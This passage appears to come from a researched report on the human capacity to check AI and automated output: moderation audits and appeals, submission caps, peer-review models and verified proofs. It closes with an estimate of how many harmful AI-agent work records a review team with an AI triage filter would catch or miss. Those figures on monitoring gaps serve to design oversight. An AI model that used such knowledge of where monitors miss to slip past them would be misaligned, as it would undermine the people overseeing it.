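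The chatbot raised participants' accuracy by about 21 points on the items they discussed with it. But their accuracy on the new items that followed was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. They became worse at recognising fake news, while their accuracy on real news barely changed.

This is weak evidence of lasting skill loss, which should also have lowered participants' accuracy at the beginning of each session, before they used the chatbot. That accuracy fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, and the decline could be due to chance. Tiredness or a temporary habit of waiting for the chatbot's answer could explain why participants did worse at the end of a session.

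The study also had no comparison group that worked without AI throughout. Participants judged only a few items at each stage, and the researchers divided the items between sessions, so the later fakes may have been harder. The clearer finding is that participants didn't get better at spotting fakes on their own, even after a month of correct explanations.

The DeepMind reviewers did get better at reviewing without AI between the first and last rounds, even though some of the pool had used it in between. They had to research each sentence and reach their own verdict, which may have given them more practice than discussing an answer with a chatbot. The improvement could also be partly due to which reviewers chose to return.

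## Checking automated decisions by sample and by appeal

With AI assistance, a person still takes part in every decision, but on the largest social media platforms, software now makes most decisions alone. People check some of these decisions afterwards by reviewing a random sample or hearing appeals from users. This takes much less human time than reviewing every item, but mistakes take effect before anyone has looked for them.

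### How much software decides alone

TikTok removed about 104 million items in the EU in the first half of 2026 for breaking its rules. Software made 94.1% of the removals without human review, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026), which cites the company's latest transparency report. The article also reports that TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the region, compared with 6,354 in October 2024. The 6,354 figure covers the first half of 2024, according to Kroet's *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* (2024). Social Media Today gives 5,807 for the end of that year, so most of the reduction came in 2025.

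People took part in the other 5.9% of removals, about 6.1 million, or roughly 13 per moderator per working day. Moderators can judge hundreds of posts a day, so they probably spend most of their time on appeals, audits and posts they leave up.

Software made most moderation decisions even before platforms adopted large language models. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) analysed 439 million decisions that eight platforms made between September 2023 and January 2024, and found that the vast majority were automated. The data came from a public database set up under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires platforms to give users a reason for each decision and to disclose any use of automation. But platforms fill in these records themselves. X, for instance, recorded all its decisions as manual while describing automated tools in its own reports.

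Meta is moving content review to language models. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, cites a Financial Times report that AI was doing 50% of the company's content review in June 2026 and that Meta wanted to reach 90% by the end of the year. The target is a share of the work, although the headline describes it as a share of the staff. It applies only to certain content formats, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026).

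In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta says it plans to use fewer outside contractors but keep people for the most serious decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. It also says it compares each model with its most experienced reviewers before letting the model make real decisions.

### Meta's test results and its staff's account

In November 2026, Meta employees told the Guardian that the change had been "a mess". *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports their complaints that the AI misses nuance, particularly in languages other than English, that it wrongly removes posts, and that users find it harder than before to get mistakes fixed. Some teams had lost half their staff.

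Meta replied that in its latest tests the AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. Both accounts could be true. Suppose human reviewers are wrong on 10% of posts in every language. AI reduces this to 8% in the languages that make up 90% of posts, but raises it to 15% in the others. The overall error rate falls to 8.7%, which is 13% fewer mistakes, but people who use the other languages see 50% more mistakes.

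bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) adds a count by a monitoring group, Repro Uncensored, which recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. That is weak evidence of more mistakes, because more users may simply have heard of the group, and some of the takedowns may have been justified.

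Meta's own audits show no general decline in the accuracy of removals up to the middle of 2026. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* gives figures of about 91% and 92% by the end of June 2026. But these are worldwide averages, which could hide a decline in particular languages, and the data end five months before the staff's complaints appeared.

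### What a random sample can show

For these audits, people label a sample of the posts Meta has acted against, and the company calculates what share actually broke its rules. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that two people may label the same post, with a third deciding if they disagree.

A sample can show that errors are rare even if it contains none. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n random checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

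(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 checks without an error, the error rate is below about 0.3%. The total number of decisions doesn't affect this limit, but 0.3% of 100 million decisions is still 300,000 errors.

When reviewers do expect to find errors, the number of checks they need is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / e²

Here p is a first guess at the error rate, e is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 is the number of standard errors that gives 95% confidence. Social Media Today reports that 97.6% of TikTok's automated decisions in the EU in late 2025 were correct, an error rate of 2.4%. The table shows the work needed to estimate such a rate, assuming three 60-second judgements per decision.

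| Margin of error | Decisions to recheck | Reviewer-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 900 | 45 |
| 0.5 points | 3,600 | 180 |
| 0.1 points | 90,000 | 4,500 |

Checking a separate sample of 3,600 for each of the EU's 24 official languages would take 4,320 hours in total, or about half a year for six full-time reviewers. That workload is small enough for platforms to publish error rates by language, which would help settle the dispute between Meta and its staff. Finding auditors who speak each language would be harder. According to Kroet, TikTok had only six moderators for Estonian in 2024, though they could have checked a sample of this size in a week.

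These calculations assume the auditors are right. Moderators often disagree, as the Reddit studies showed, so an error rate as low as 2.4% could depend heavily on who does the rechecking. Auditors who can see the software's decision may also defer to it, and people tend to miss things they rarely see. If auditors caught only 70% of the errors, a measured rate of 2.4% would mean a true rate of 3.4%. A platform can test for this by hiding the software's decisions and adding known mistakes to the sample.

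### Correcting a model's labels with human ones

Platforms also use models to label the samples. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest runs every day to estimate prevalence, the share of views that go to content that breaks a rule. Labelling the sampled posts with a language model was about 15 times faster than human review and cost more than 90% less.

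The model makes mistakes, so people also label a random part of the sample to estimate the share of bad posts it catches and the share of harmless posts it wrongly flags (f). The platform can then correct the measured prevalence with the formula given earlier for AI-text detectors.

Suppose 0.1% of views go to bad posts, and the model catches 90% of those views but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Measured prevalence is then 0.19%, almost twice the true figure, because harmless views outnumber bad ones 999 to one.

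The correction recovers the true prevalence of 0.1%, but only if people know f, the false-alarm rate, precisely. If they check 1,000 harmless posts and find no false alarms, f could still be as high as 0.3%, which is more than the measured prevalence. Estimating f to within 0.02 percentage points would take about 96,000 human labels. Using a model to label posts therefore saves the least human work when the harm is rare.

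Pinterest normally tracks the uncorrected figure and applies the correction once f reaches about a tenth of measured prevalence. If measured prevalence jumps, the system relabels the same posts, and experts check the ones that most affect the estimate before the company accepts the change as real.

### Errors that an audit leaves in place

Even an accurate audit counts errors without correcting them. TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU in the second half of 2025, and software alone made 93.8% of those removals, or about 105 million. If 2.4% of the automated removals were wrong, TikTok mistakenly removed about 2.5 million items in six months, or nearly 14,000 a day.

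TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reports 99.2% accuracy on 27.8 million removals for the previous six months. The error rate then appears to have tripled, but Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* notes that the later total included comments for the first time. Comments may be harder to judge because they are short and depend on context, so the software may not have become worse at judging videos.

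The same errors can also look common or rare depending on the denominator. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta estimated that about one in ten of its removals was wrong, but that it had wrongly removed fewer than one in 1,000 of all posts. The second figure is low mainly because Meta removes few posts, so the first is more useful for deciding whether to trust a removal.

Averages over long reporting periods can hide short failures. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) discloses that a bug briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals in late 2025. If an error rate of 9% doubled for three days, the quarterly average would rise only to 9.3%. Daily samples would be more likely to catch such a failure, but each would need to be large enough to distinguish a real change from random variation.

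Rare, severe errors are the hardest to measure. To show that they affect fewer than one decision in a million, reviewers would have to check about three million decisions and find no such errors. If each check takes three 60-second judgements, that is 150,000 hours of work. Even at a rate of one in a million, software that took 105 million actions would make about 100 such errors. A person should therefore check each case before the platform acts if a mistake could lead to someone being wrongly reported to the police.

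Pinterest makes rare harms easier to measure by sampling popular and risky-looking posts more often, then giving each of them less weight in the estimate. For example, a platform might have a million posts, of which 1,000 are bad. Software marks 10,000 posts as risky, including 800 of the bad ones. A simple random sample of 2,000 posts would contain about two bad ones, and the estimated number of bad posts would typically be off by about 700. Checking 1,000 risky posts and 1,000 others would reduce the typical error to about 450. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 bad posts that the software didn't mark as risky.

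### Harmful posts that stay up

Checking removals can't show how much harmful material the software misses. If it removes 1,000 posts and 976 of them broke the rules, its removals are 97.6% accurate. But if the platform had 2,000 such posts in total, the software missed 1,024. A platform could even raise this accuracy figure by removing only the most obvious violations.

To measure what stays up, a platform has to sample what users see. Facebook (2019) compares this to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air. Its recent figures show why it is necessary to sample both views and removals. Violent and graphic content rose from about 0.15% of Facebook views in the last quarter of 2025 to about 0.20% in the second quarter of 2026, which Meta attributes to world events. This rise was not reflected in the accuracy of removals.

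Over the same period, nudity and sexual activity fell from about 0.10% of views to 0.07%. Meta credits the language models it now uses to find such content. But in March it had announced that AI would also help measure prevalence from the next report, so part of the fall could come from the new method. If the models that remove posts and those that measure prevalence miss the same material, Meta will count it as harmless. A smaller sample labelled only by people would help reveal what the models missed.

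Changes in human labelling can have a similar effect. When Meta improved its reviewers' training in 2025, measured prevalence rose in several categories, and Meta attributed this largely to how reviewers labelled the samples. To separate changes in labelling from changes in actual prevalence, a platform could have reviewers relabel some old samples under the new method.

### Why appeals aren't a random sample

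Users provide another check by appealing decisions. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that users in the EU appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems and platforms reversed 30% of them, almost 50 million.

People are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case, so a 30% reversal rate doesn't mean that 30% of all decisions were wrong. Suppose software removes a million posts and 2.4% of the removals are wrong. If a quarter of the users whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, along with 1.5% of the others, the platform receives about 20,600 appeals. If it decides every appeal correctly, it reverses 6,000, or 29%, which is about 12 times the error rate.

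In this example, 18,000 wrongful removals also go unchallenged. Some users don't know that they can appeal, or don't think a single comment is worth the trouble. A platform can estimate how many of these errors remain by auditing a random sample of removals that nobody appealed. It can use appeals to look for patterns, such as an unusual number of successful appeals involving one rule or language.

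User reports of harmful posts have the same weakness as a measure. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the prevalence of harmful posts and the number of user reports that reviewers confirmed. Users may not report content they sought out, and rare harms produce few reports.

### What independent reviewers found

Under the DSA, users can also take a dispute to an independent body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, Threads and Pinterest. It received more than 24,000 disputes and made about 10,300 decisions in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report*.

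The centre could examine the content in only 2,907 of the cases it decided, or 28%, and it disagreed with the platform in 59% of them. The rate was 52% for posts that platforms had removed and 63% for posts they had left up. The other 72% of its decisions were default rulings for the user, which the centre may issue when a platform doesn't supply the content within 30 days. Users won 88% of cases if default rulings are included, but a default ruling doesn't show whether the platform made a mistake.

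The 59% isn't an error rate for the platforms either, because advocacy groups submitted many of the cases and about two-thirds of the decisions on posts left up concerned alleged hate speech. The centre disagreed with platforms in 70% of those hate speech decisions, just under half of the decisions on other posts left up, and 31% of those on alleged misinformation. Reviewers often disagree about hate speech, so some of these cases may be differences of judgement rather than clear mistakes.

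The cases support some of the concern about smaller languages. The Slovak organisation digiQ submitted posts that attacked Roma people, migrants and other groups, most of them in Slovak. The centre disagreed with the platforms on 84% of those it could examine. But digiQ chose which posts to submit, so the result doesn't show how often platforms miss Slovak hate speech overall.

Independent review is also slow. Decisions took an average of 65 days, and by then most of a post's audience has probably seen it. Platforms don't have to follow the rulings, and after more than 1,000 decisions on cases from digiQ and two similar groups, the centre knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out.

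It could do even less about suspended accounts. Users sent more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts, but Meta supplied the content for fewer than 100 of them. Meta has promised that people will make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, but outsiders can rarely check those decisions.

### The EU's rule on human involvement

The DSA allows platforms to moderate automatically but limits automation once a user complains. Under Article 20, qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and a platform may not make those decisions by automated means alone. The law doesn't specify how many staff a platform needs, as the Commission's Henna Virkkunen confirmed when asked about TikTok's moderation (Virkkunen, 2025, *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission*).

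The article doesn't set a minimum time per complaint either. A reviewer who studies each post would meet the requirement, but a platform might argue that one person overseeing thousands of automated decisions does too. The Commission has already objected to other parts of Meta's process. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* describes the Commission's provisional view that Meta's systems for reporting illegal content and challenging moderation decisions don't comply with the law.

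It would be feasible to have a person judge every appeal. Spread over two years, 165 million appeals average about 226,000 a day across all platforms in the EU. If each appeal needed one 60-second judgement, this would take about 630 reviewers working six productive hours a day. Three judgements per appeal would take about 1,900 reviewers, roughly half as many as the moderators TikTok alone has for the EU.

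## Limiting what enters review

AI triage, AI assistance and audit samples are ways to handle however many items arrive. An organisation can also reduce that number, or change what people send so that each item takes less time to check. It can cap submissions, make people earn the right to submit more, charge fees or deposits, require authors to disclose their use of AI, or ask for work that a computer can check.

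### The argument for limiting inflow

Naito argues that adding reviewers only buys time. If the work to be reviewed grows by a fixed percentage each year and capacity stays the same, multiplying capacity once by k postpones the overload by:

extra years = ln(k) / ln(1 + growth rate)

If the amount of material to review grows 30% a year, doubling capacity delays the point when reviewers fall behind by 2.6 years, and even a permanent 95% cut in the work delays it by only 11.4. Halving the growth rate to 15% nearly doubles the time left before that point.

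Naito therefore proposes a cap on the total work admitted to review. Software would estimate each submission's workload from countable features such as pages, claims and references, so nobody would have to judge the content to decide what gets in. Anything above the cap would wait. In simulations, the cap postponed overload by a median of three years compared with adding capacity alone. The inputs were assumptions rather than measurements, and in most runs the advantage disappeared if the cap's effect wore off within about six years.

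### How X limits AI note writers

X limits AI writers on Community Notes according to their results. A new AI writer first submits practice notes that raters never see, and software checks the latest 50. At least 95% of the notes must have working links, and at least 98% must pass a filter for harassment and abuse. A model also predicts how helpful people will find each note. At least 30% of the notes must score above the weakest fifth of published notes, and no more than 30% may score as low as the weakest twentieth.

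This test uses no rater time and excludes few writers. Miller and colleagues report that 65 accounts began it and 13 never submitted 50 notes. Of the other 52, five failed the quality checks.

The daily quota is stricter. It depends on the writer's hit rate:

hit rate = (helpful notes − unhelpful notes) / all counted notes

The count includes notes without a verdict, but the 14-day version leaves out those with fewer than ten ratings, so writers don't lose quota just because few people saw a post. X uses this version or the rate over the last 100 notes, whichever is higher.

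| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day | Helpful minus unhelpful notes per day |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 50 | 5 |
| 15% | 200 | 30 |
| 20% | 500 (the maximum) | 100 |

Doubling the hit rate from 10% to 20% multiplies the quota by ten, so writers gain a lot from holding back weak notes. Human writers average 10.4% helpful and 9.0% unhelpful on notes with enough ratings. The difference is a hit rate of 1.4%, which would allow an AI writer about five notes a day.

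The same rule discourages work on hard posts. Suppose an AI writer has a hit rate of 20% on easy posts and 5% on hard ones. If it gives a fifth of its notes to hard posts, its overall hit rate falls to 17% and its quota falls from 500 to 320. Its daily total of helpful minus unhelpful notes falls from 100 to about 54. An accurate note that gets no verdict because it divides raters counts the same as a useless note that gets no verdict. The quota gives AI writers another reason to avoid the partisan claims that Community Notes already covers poorly.

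Other rules limit how much damage a writer can do quickly. Its quota drops to five notes a day if three of the last five verdicts on its notes were "not helpful", and to two if eight of the last ten were. A writer also can't submit more than five times its recent daily average, though this limit never falls below five notes. But the quota appears to apply to each account separately, so an operator with six accounts, such as X, could submit up to 3,000 notes a day.

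### AI conferences

Scientific conferences face a similar problem, but their reviewers are scarcer because judging a paper takes hours and specialist knowledge. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, reports that the AI conference AAAI received nearly 29,000 papers for 2026, about twice as many as the year before. Its reviewing committee tripled to 28,000 people, so the number of papers per member fell by about a third.

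That is evidence against Naito's assumption that capacity grows slowly. AAAI had 75,000 authors, who are also potential reviewers. But a larger committee doesn't necessarily have more expertise per paper, and AAAI can't triple its size every year.

Growth has continued since then. In a social media post, the computer scientist Hiemstra (2026) gave an unofficial count of 60,000 submissions to ICLR 2027. At ICLR's usual four reviews per paper, these would need 240,000 reviews, or nearly a million hours of work if each review takes four hours.

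Some reviewers use AI to write their reviews. Naito cites an estimate that 21% of reviews at ICLR 2026 were fully AI-generated. At that rate, a paper with four reviews would have, on average, only 3.2 that involved any human input. If the fully AI-generated reviews were spread at random, about 61% of such papers would have at least one.

Rules against using AI are hard to enforce. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) describes a randomised experiment at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference with more than 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers. Some reviewers had to work without AI, while others could use it in limited ways. The choice of policy had almost no effect on scores, decisions or reviewers' confidence. In a survey of 1,486 reviewers afterwards, 22.5% of those under the ban said they had used AI, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy said they had used it in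 ways the policy prohibited. The experiment therefore compares two policies, not reviews written with AI and reviews written without it.

Disclosure rules also depend on authors' honesty. Naito points out that an institution that can't verify disclosures still has to treat every submission as possibly AI-generated.

Conferences have also tried to improve papers before submission. ICLR offered authors private feedback from a Google AI tool in September 2026. *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) reports that when ICML used the tool earlier, 35.4% of responding authors with theoretical results said it had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Such corrections save reviewers from finding the same mistakes, but they don't reduce the number of papers. Better presentation could also make weak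 papers harder to recognise.

### arXiv's restrictions

Researchers use arXiv to share papers before peer review. Its volunteer moderators check that submissions meet basic scholarly standards but don't review the results in depth. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. If that growth continued, doubling the number of moderators would offset about two years of growth.

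arXiv has restricted submissions in several steps (Gault, 2026). In late 2025, its computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers that hadn't passed peer review. In January 2026, arXiv began requiring newcomers to get an endorsement from an established author. In May, it announced one-year bans for authors who submit unchecked AI output. Since October, each person has been limited to two new papers per calendar month and three under consideration at once.

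arXiv's ban requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that don't exist, according to CERN Courier (2026). A section chair has to confirm each ban, and authors can appeal, which protects honest authors but takes time. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports experts' doubts that arXiv can police the rule at scale. Fabricated references are still uncommon but are becoming more frequent. The Next Web cites research that found at least one fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 papers in 2023 and one of every 277 in early 2026.

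The monthly cap didn't reduce total submissions in its first month. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October. October has one more day than September, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%, and one month is too short to judge the policy.

The cap would probably have little effect on the total, at least in mathematics. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, counted papers per author in mathematics from January to August 2026. Only 0.49% of active authors had ten or more, although that was up from 0.21% a year earlier. The cap would allow 16 in the same period. It also counts only the papers a person submits themselves, so members of large teams can take turns submitting, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) notes.

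The cap might still save moderators a lot of work. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a small share of authors submit many poor papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. Moderator hours per month would therefore be a better measure of the cap's success than total submissions.

### Bug reports and deposits

Open-source software projects also accept work from strangers, including reports of security flaws. The maintainers of curl, a popular tool for transferring data, used to pay for valid reports. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (January 2026) that the payments would stop. Fewer than one in 20 reports received in 2025 described a real vulnerability. If each report took an hour to assess, maintainers would spend more than 20 hours for every real vulnerability reported.

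Rewards attract poor reports when writing them costs almost nothing. If a project pays a reward B for a valid report, keeps a deposit d when a report is invalid, and writing the report costs c, submitting pays when the chance p that it is valid satisfies:

p > (c + d) / (B + d)

Suppose a project pays $500 for each valid report of a flaw and requires no deposit. If a report takes $100 worth of work, submitting it is profitable on average only when its chance of success is above 20%. If AI cuts the cost of the work to $1, that threshold falls to 0.2%. A deposit of about $124, refunded for valid reports, would restore the 20% threshold. It would cost a reporter who is 80% sure about $25 on average, but someone who can't spare $124 couldn't submit at all. Ending the reward would remove the financial motive to submit weak reports without creating this barrier, but it would also remove the financial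 motive to report real flaws.

More accurate AI reports wouldn't necessarily reduce the total workload. Naito separates judging an item from responding to it. Maintainers can close a false report, but they have to fix a real flaw. If accuracy rose from 5% to 50% on 100 reports, they would have 50 flaws to fix instead of five. Fixing them would make the software safer but take the maintainers more time.

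### Two models of peer review under cheap production

A cap on submissions helps most when their number is the main problem. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) shows how peer review could deteriorate even with a fixed number of researchers. In its economic model, researchers know how good their work is, but the editor sees only its scope (how ambitious and extensive it is). The editor uses scope to decide how deeply to review each paper. Reviewers volunteer more time when they expect their reviews to establish more valuable knowledge.

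Scope helps editors identify strong papers only while weaker researchers find it hard to imitate. Suppose a weaker researcher would gain six points by imitating a strong paper, and each unit of scope takes two points' worth of effort. Requiring three units removes the incentive. If AI cuts the effort to half a point per unit, the editor has to require 12 units, and reviewers have to check all of them. Eventually the editor must treat strong and weak papers more alike, so reviewers spend more of their time on weak work and may volunteer less time.

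Achim proves that beyond some point, cheaper production stops increasing verified knowledge and reviewer time, and may reduce both, even if the editor makes the best possible decisions. Society might still benefit overall because research costs less to produce. If the editor could see quality directly, cheaper production would never reduce verified knowledge or reviewer time.

Achim cites data from one large submission system, where people accepted 43% of review invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024. But invitations more than doubled over the eight years the data cover, so the number accepted may have held steady. The figures therefore don't show that reviewers as a group are withdrawing.

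You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, focus on volume instead. Reviewers properly check a share q of claims and judge the rest by appearances, such as polish or small gains on a benchmark. Once claims exceed capacity, q is capacity divided by the work needed to check everything. The correlation between papers' scores and their true value is then:

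correlation = 1 / √(1 + (1 − q)² × noise)

Noise is the variance of reviewers' errors when they judge by appearances, divided by the variance in papers' true value. If noise is 1, the correlation is 1 when reviewers check everything, 0.89 when they check half and 0.71 when they check nothing. The formula is somewhat optimistic because it treats every paper's score as a blend of both kinds of judgement. If reviewers instead fully checked half the papers and didn't check the rest, the correlation would be 0.82 rather than 0.89.

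Their model also predicts when authors stop putting effort into being right. Suppose the first hour of real work adds one point to a paper's score, and an hour of polishing adds 0.8 points if nobody checks. When reviewers check half the claims, polishing adds only 0.4 points on average, so real work adds more. If AI makes polishing three times as effective, its average gain rises to 1.2 points, more than real work adds. Authors can switch to polishing while a conference's scores still look reliable.

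The model includes no penalty for authors whose work fails a check. If they lost one point for failing, the average gain from polishing would fall to 0.7, and real work would again earn more. This is one argument for penalties like arXiv's ban, provided that checks are frequent enough.

Better verification would help in both models, but they differ on the effect of caps. In the model by You et al., halving the number of claims can double the share that reviewers check. In Achim's model, a cap on numbers wouldn't stop imitation, so the editor needs better information about quality, or fees that rise with scope. You et al. want AI to run code and look for errors instead of predicting the scores that people would give. Both models are theoretical, and neither predicts when a particular conference or journal would reach the point of decline.

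### Work that a computer can check

Some fields can ask authors for work that software can verify. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge released the proof on 20 November. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, it consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step. At ten seconds per line, one person working six hours a day, 250 days a year, would need more than 31 years to read it. The communities certified the proof as correct on 21 November, after several independent checks.

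People still have to make sure the computer has checked the right theorem. Lean shows that a conclusion follows from its definitions and axioms, but it can't check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. If someone had defined the central function wrongly, Lean could have accepted a valid proof of something else. Reviewers also have to confirm that a formal proof doesn't rely on an extra, unproved assumption. These checks cover a tiny part of the text, so they take little longer for a long proof than for a short one.

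In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein describes computer checks that confirmed a 76,000-line version of the proof, posted five days after a longer first version. Mathematicians also want to understand why the theorem is true and which of the proof's ideas are useful elsewhere. Reading the shorter version at ten seconds a line would take about 211 hours, and understanding it would probably take much longer.

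This approach could do part of the work in other fields. Software can check whether a reference exists or whether code reproduces a paper's results. A bug report can include a test that makes the program crash, but a maintainer still has to decide whether the crash is a security risk. No comparable test can establish that a social media post is misleading or that an experiment asked a worthwhile question.

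### The cost to honest newcomers

The endorsement requirement probably burdens newcomers more than any other arXiv rule. An email address from a reputable institution used to be enough, but first-time authors now need support from an established arXiv author in their field (Library Learning Space, 2026). Suppose 1,000 newcomers want to submit a paper each, and 300 of the papers are worthless. If the requirement stops 90% of the worthless papers and 10% of the others, it keeps out 270 worthless papers and 70 good ones. Those 70 would mostly come from people without the right contacts. Endorsers also have to read the papers or vouch for strangers, so some of the work moves from moderators to other researchers.

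The monthly cap is milder for newcomers, since few of them write more than 24 papers a year. But Avasthi (2026) notes that rejected papers count towards it, so one mistaken rejection uses up half of that month's allowance. Avasthi also objects that how much science gets recorded now depends on how much time volunteer moderators have. But unlimited submissions hurt honest authors too, because the flood of poor papers can delay good ones by days or weeks, according to Dietterich.

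X's system lets newcomers join without contacts. Once an AI writer passes the entry test, it can submit ten notes a day until it has submitted 20, and after that its quota depends on its results. A journal or preprint server could give unknown authors a small trial allowance too. This would work best where software can do most of the first check, since moderators would otherwise have to read every trial paper. If that took too much time, arXiv could waive its endorsement rule for a random sample of newcomers and count their good papers to see how much good work the rule keeps out.

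## An estimate of how much AI output people can oversee

Even when an organisation limits submissions, people have to judge what gets through. The capacity formula roughly estimates how much they can judge. Researchers have measured most of its inputs for Community Notes, but most inputs for records of AI agents' work have to be assumed because AI companies publish few figures on human review.

### What X's volunteers can produce

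| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings per day, or N × h × 3600 / t | about 174,000 | Measured total, uncertain period |
| Ratings per helpful note (r), human writers | 908 | Measured |
| Ratings per helpful note (r), AI writers | 304 | Measured on the posts AI writers chose |

R Street Institute's data contain 35,521,327 ratings over the 204 days from 1 September 2025 to 23 March 2026, or about 174,000 a day. That is enough for about 190 helpful notes a day if people write them all, at 908 ratings per note, or 570 if AI writes them all, at 304 ratings per note. The actual total was 40,791 helpful notes, or 200 a day. This is close to the lower estimate because people wrote most of the notes.

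The ratings may cover fewer than 204 days. R Street Institute's monthly counts add up to 471,594 notes, but its overall total is 423,915, possibly because that total leaves out most of September. The entire difference is in human notes. If the ratings also cover only about 180 days, the daily average rises to 197,000 ratings, enough for about 220 helpful notes a day at the human rate or 650 at the AI rate.

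The higher estimates also assume that AI writers would do as well on every post as on the ones they chose. On a shared set of posts, Li and Bakker's figures implied about 455 ratings per helpful AI note, which would give about 380 notes a day.

Newer data support a similar upper range. In June 2026, X's Community Writer produced 52% of helpful notes with 22% of ratings. If every writer used ratings that efficiently, the programme's output would rise from about 250 helpful notes a day to about 590. Even then, most ratings would go to notes that don't become helpful. Miller and colleagues found that only 29% of ratings on the Community Writer's notes went to notes that became helpful, compared with 17% for the top human writers.

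The crowd is limited by which notes volunteers choose to rate, as well as by their total time. If ratings had been split evenly, each note in R Street Institute's data would have received about 84, far more than the ten a note generally needs to be marked helpful. But in June, 54% of the notes without a verdict had fewer than ten ratings. Directing raters to neglected notes could therefore help without recruiting anyone, though it wouldn't settle notes that raters disagree about.

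The largest feed for AI writers contains about 24,400 posts a day that users have questioned in some way. Between 190 and 570 helpful notes would cover 0.8% to 2.3% of them. The notes would cover a higher share of the misleading posts, because many posts in the feed don't need a note.

### What a team reading agents' records can find

A record of an AI agent's work contains the agent's instructions, the commands it ran and their results, and often its written reasoning. The inputs below are all assumptions.

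| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Reviewers (N) | 200 |
| Productive hours per day (h) | 5 |
| Time per record (t) | 15 minutes |
| Judgements per verdict (r) | 1 |
| Records per day (A) | 1,000,000 |
| Seriously bad records | 1 in 10,000, or 100 a day |
| Bad records the filter flags | 80% |
| Flagged bad records that reviewers recognise | 80% |

The team can read 4,000 records a day, or 0.4% of the total. If it chose them at random, it would read one of the 100 bad records every two or three days and sometimes fail to recognise it.

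With AI triage, the filter flags 80 of the 100 bad records, and reviewers recognise 64 of those. The other 36 bad records get through, 20 because the filter missed them and 16 because a reviewer did.

This works only if the filter raises few false alarms. It can wrongly flag at most 0.39% of harmless records if the queue is to stay within 4,000. The Norwegian mammography system had to flag 9.1% of cancer-free examinations to catch about 80% of cancers. A filter with that false-alarm rate would send people 91,000 harmless records a day, enough work for about 4,550 reviewers. A team of 200 who read a random part of that queue would find about three bad records a day.

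### Which inputs matter most

The table changes one assumption at a time. When the filter flags more records than the team can read, reviewers read a random sample of the queue.

| Change | Bad records found per day | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 36 |
| Reviews take 7.5 minutes | 64 | 36 |
| Reviews take 30 minutes | 32 | 68 |
| Volume doubles | 64 | 136 |
| Filter flags 95% of bad records | 76 | 24 |
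| Filter flags 40% of bad records | 32 | 68 |
| Reviewers recognise 40% of bad records | 32 | 68 |
| Filter raises ten times as many false alarms | 7 | 93 |

The filter matters most because its recall limits how many problems people can find, and its false alarms affect how much of the queue they can read. Once the team can read everything the filter flags, faster reviews help only if the team uses the spare time to lower the filter's threshold.

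Growth makes a good filter even more important. If volume doubled every year, it would reach 8 million records a day after three years, 800 of them bad. The same team would still find 64 and miss 736. Finding 64% of the bad records, as before, would take 1,600 reviewers, or a filter with the same recall and about a ninth of the false-alarm rate.

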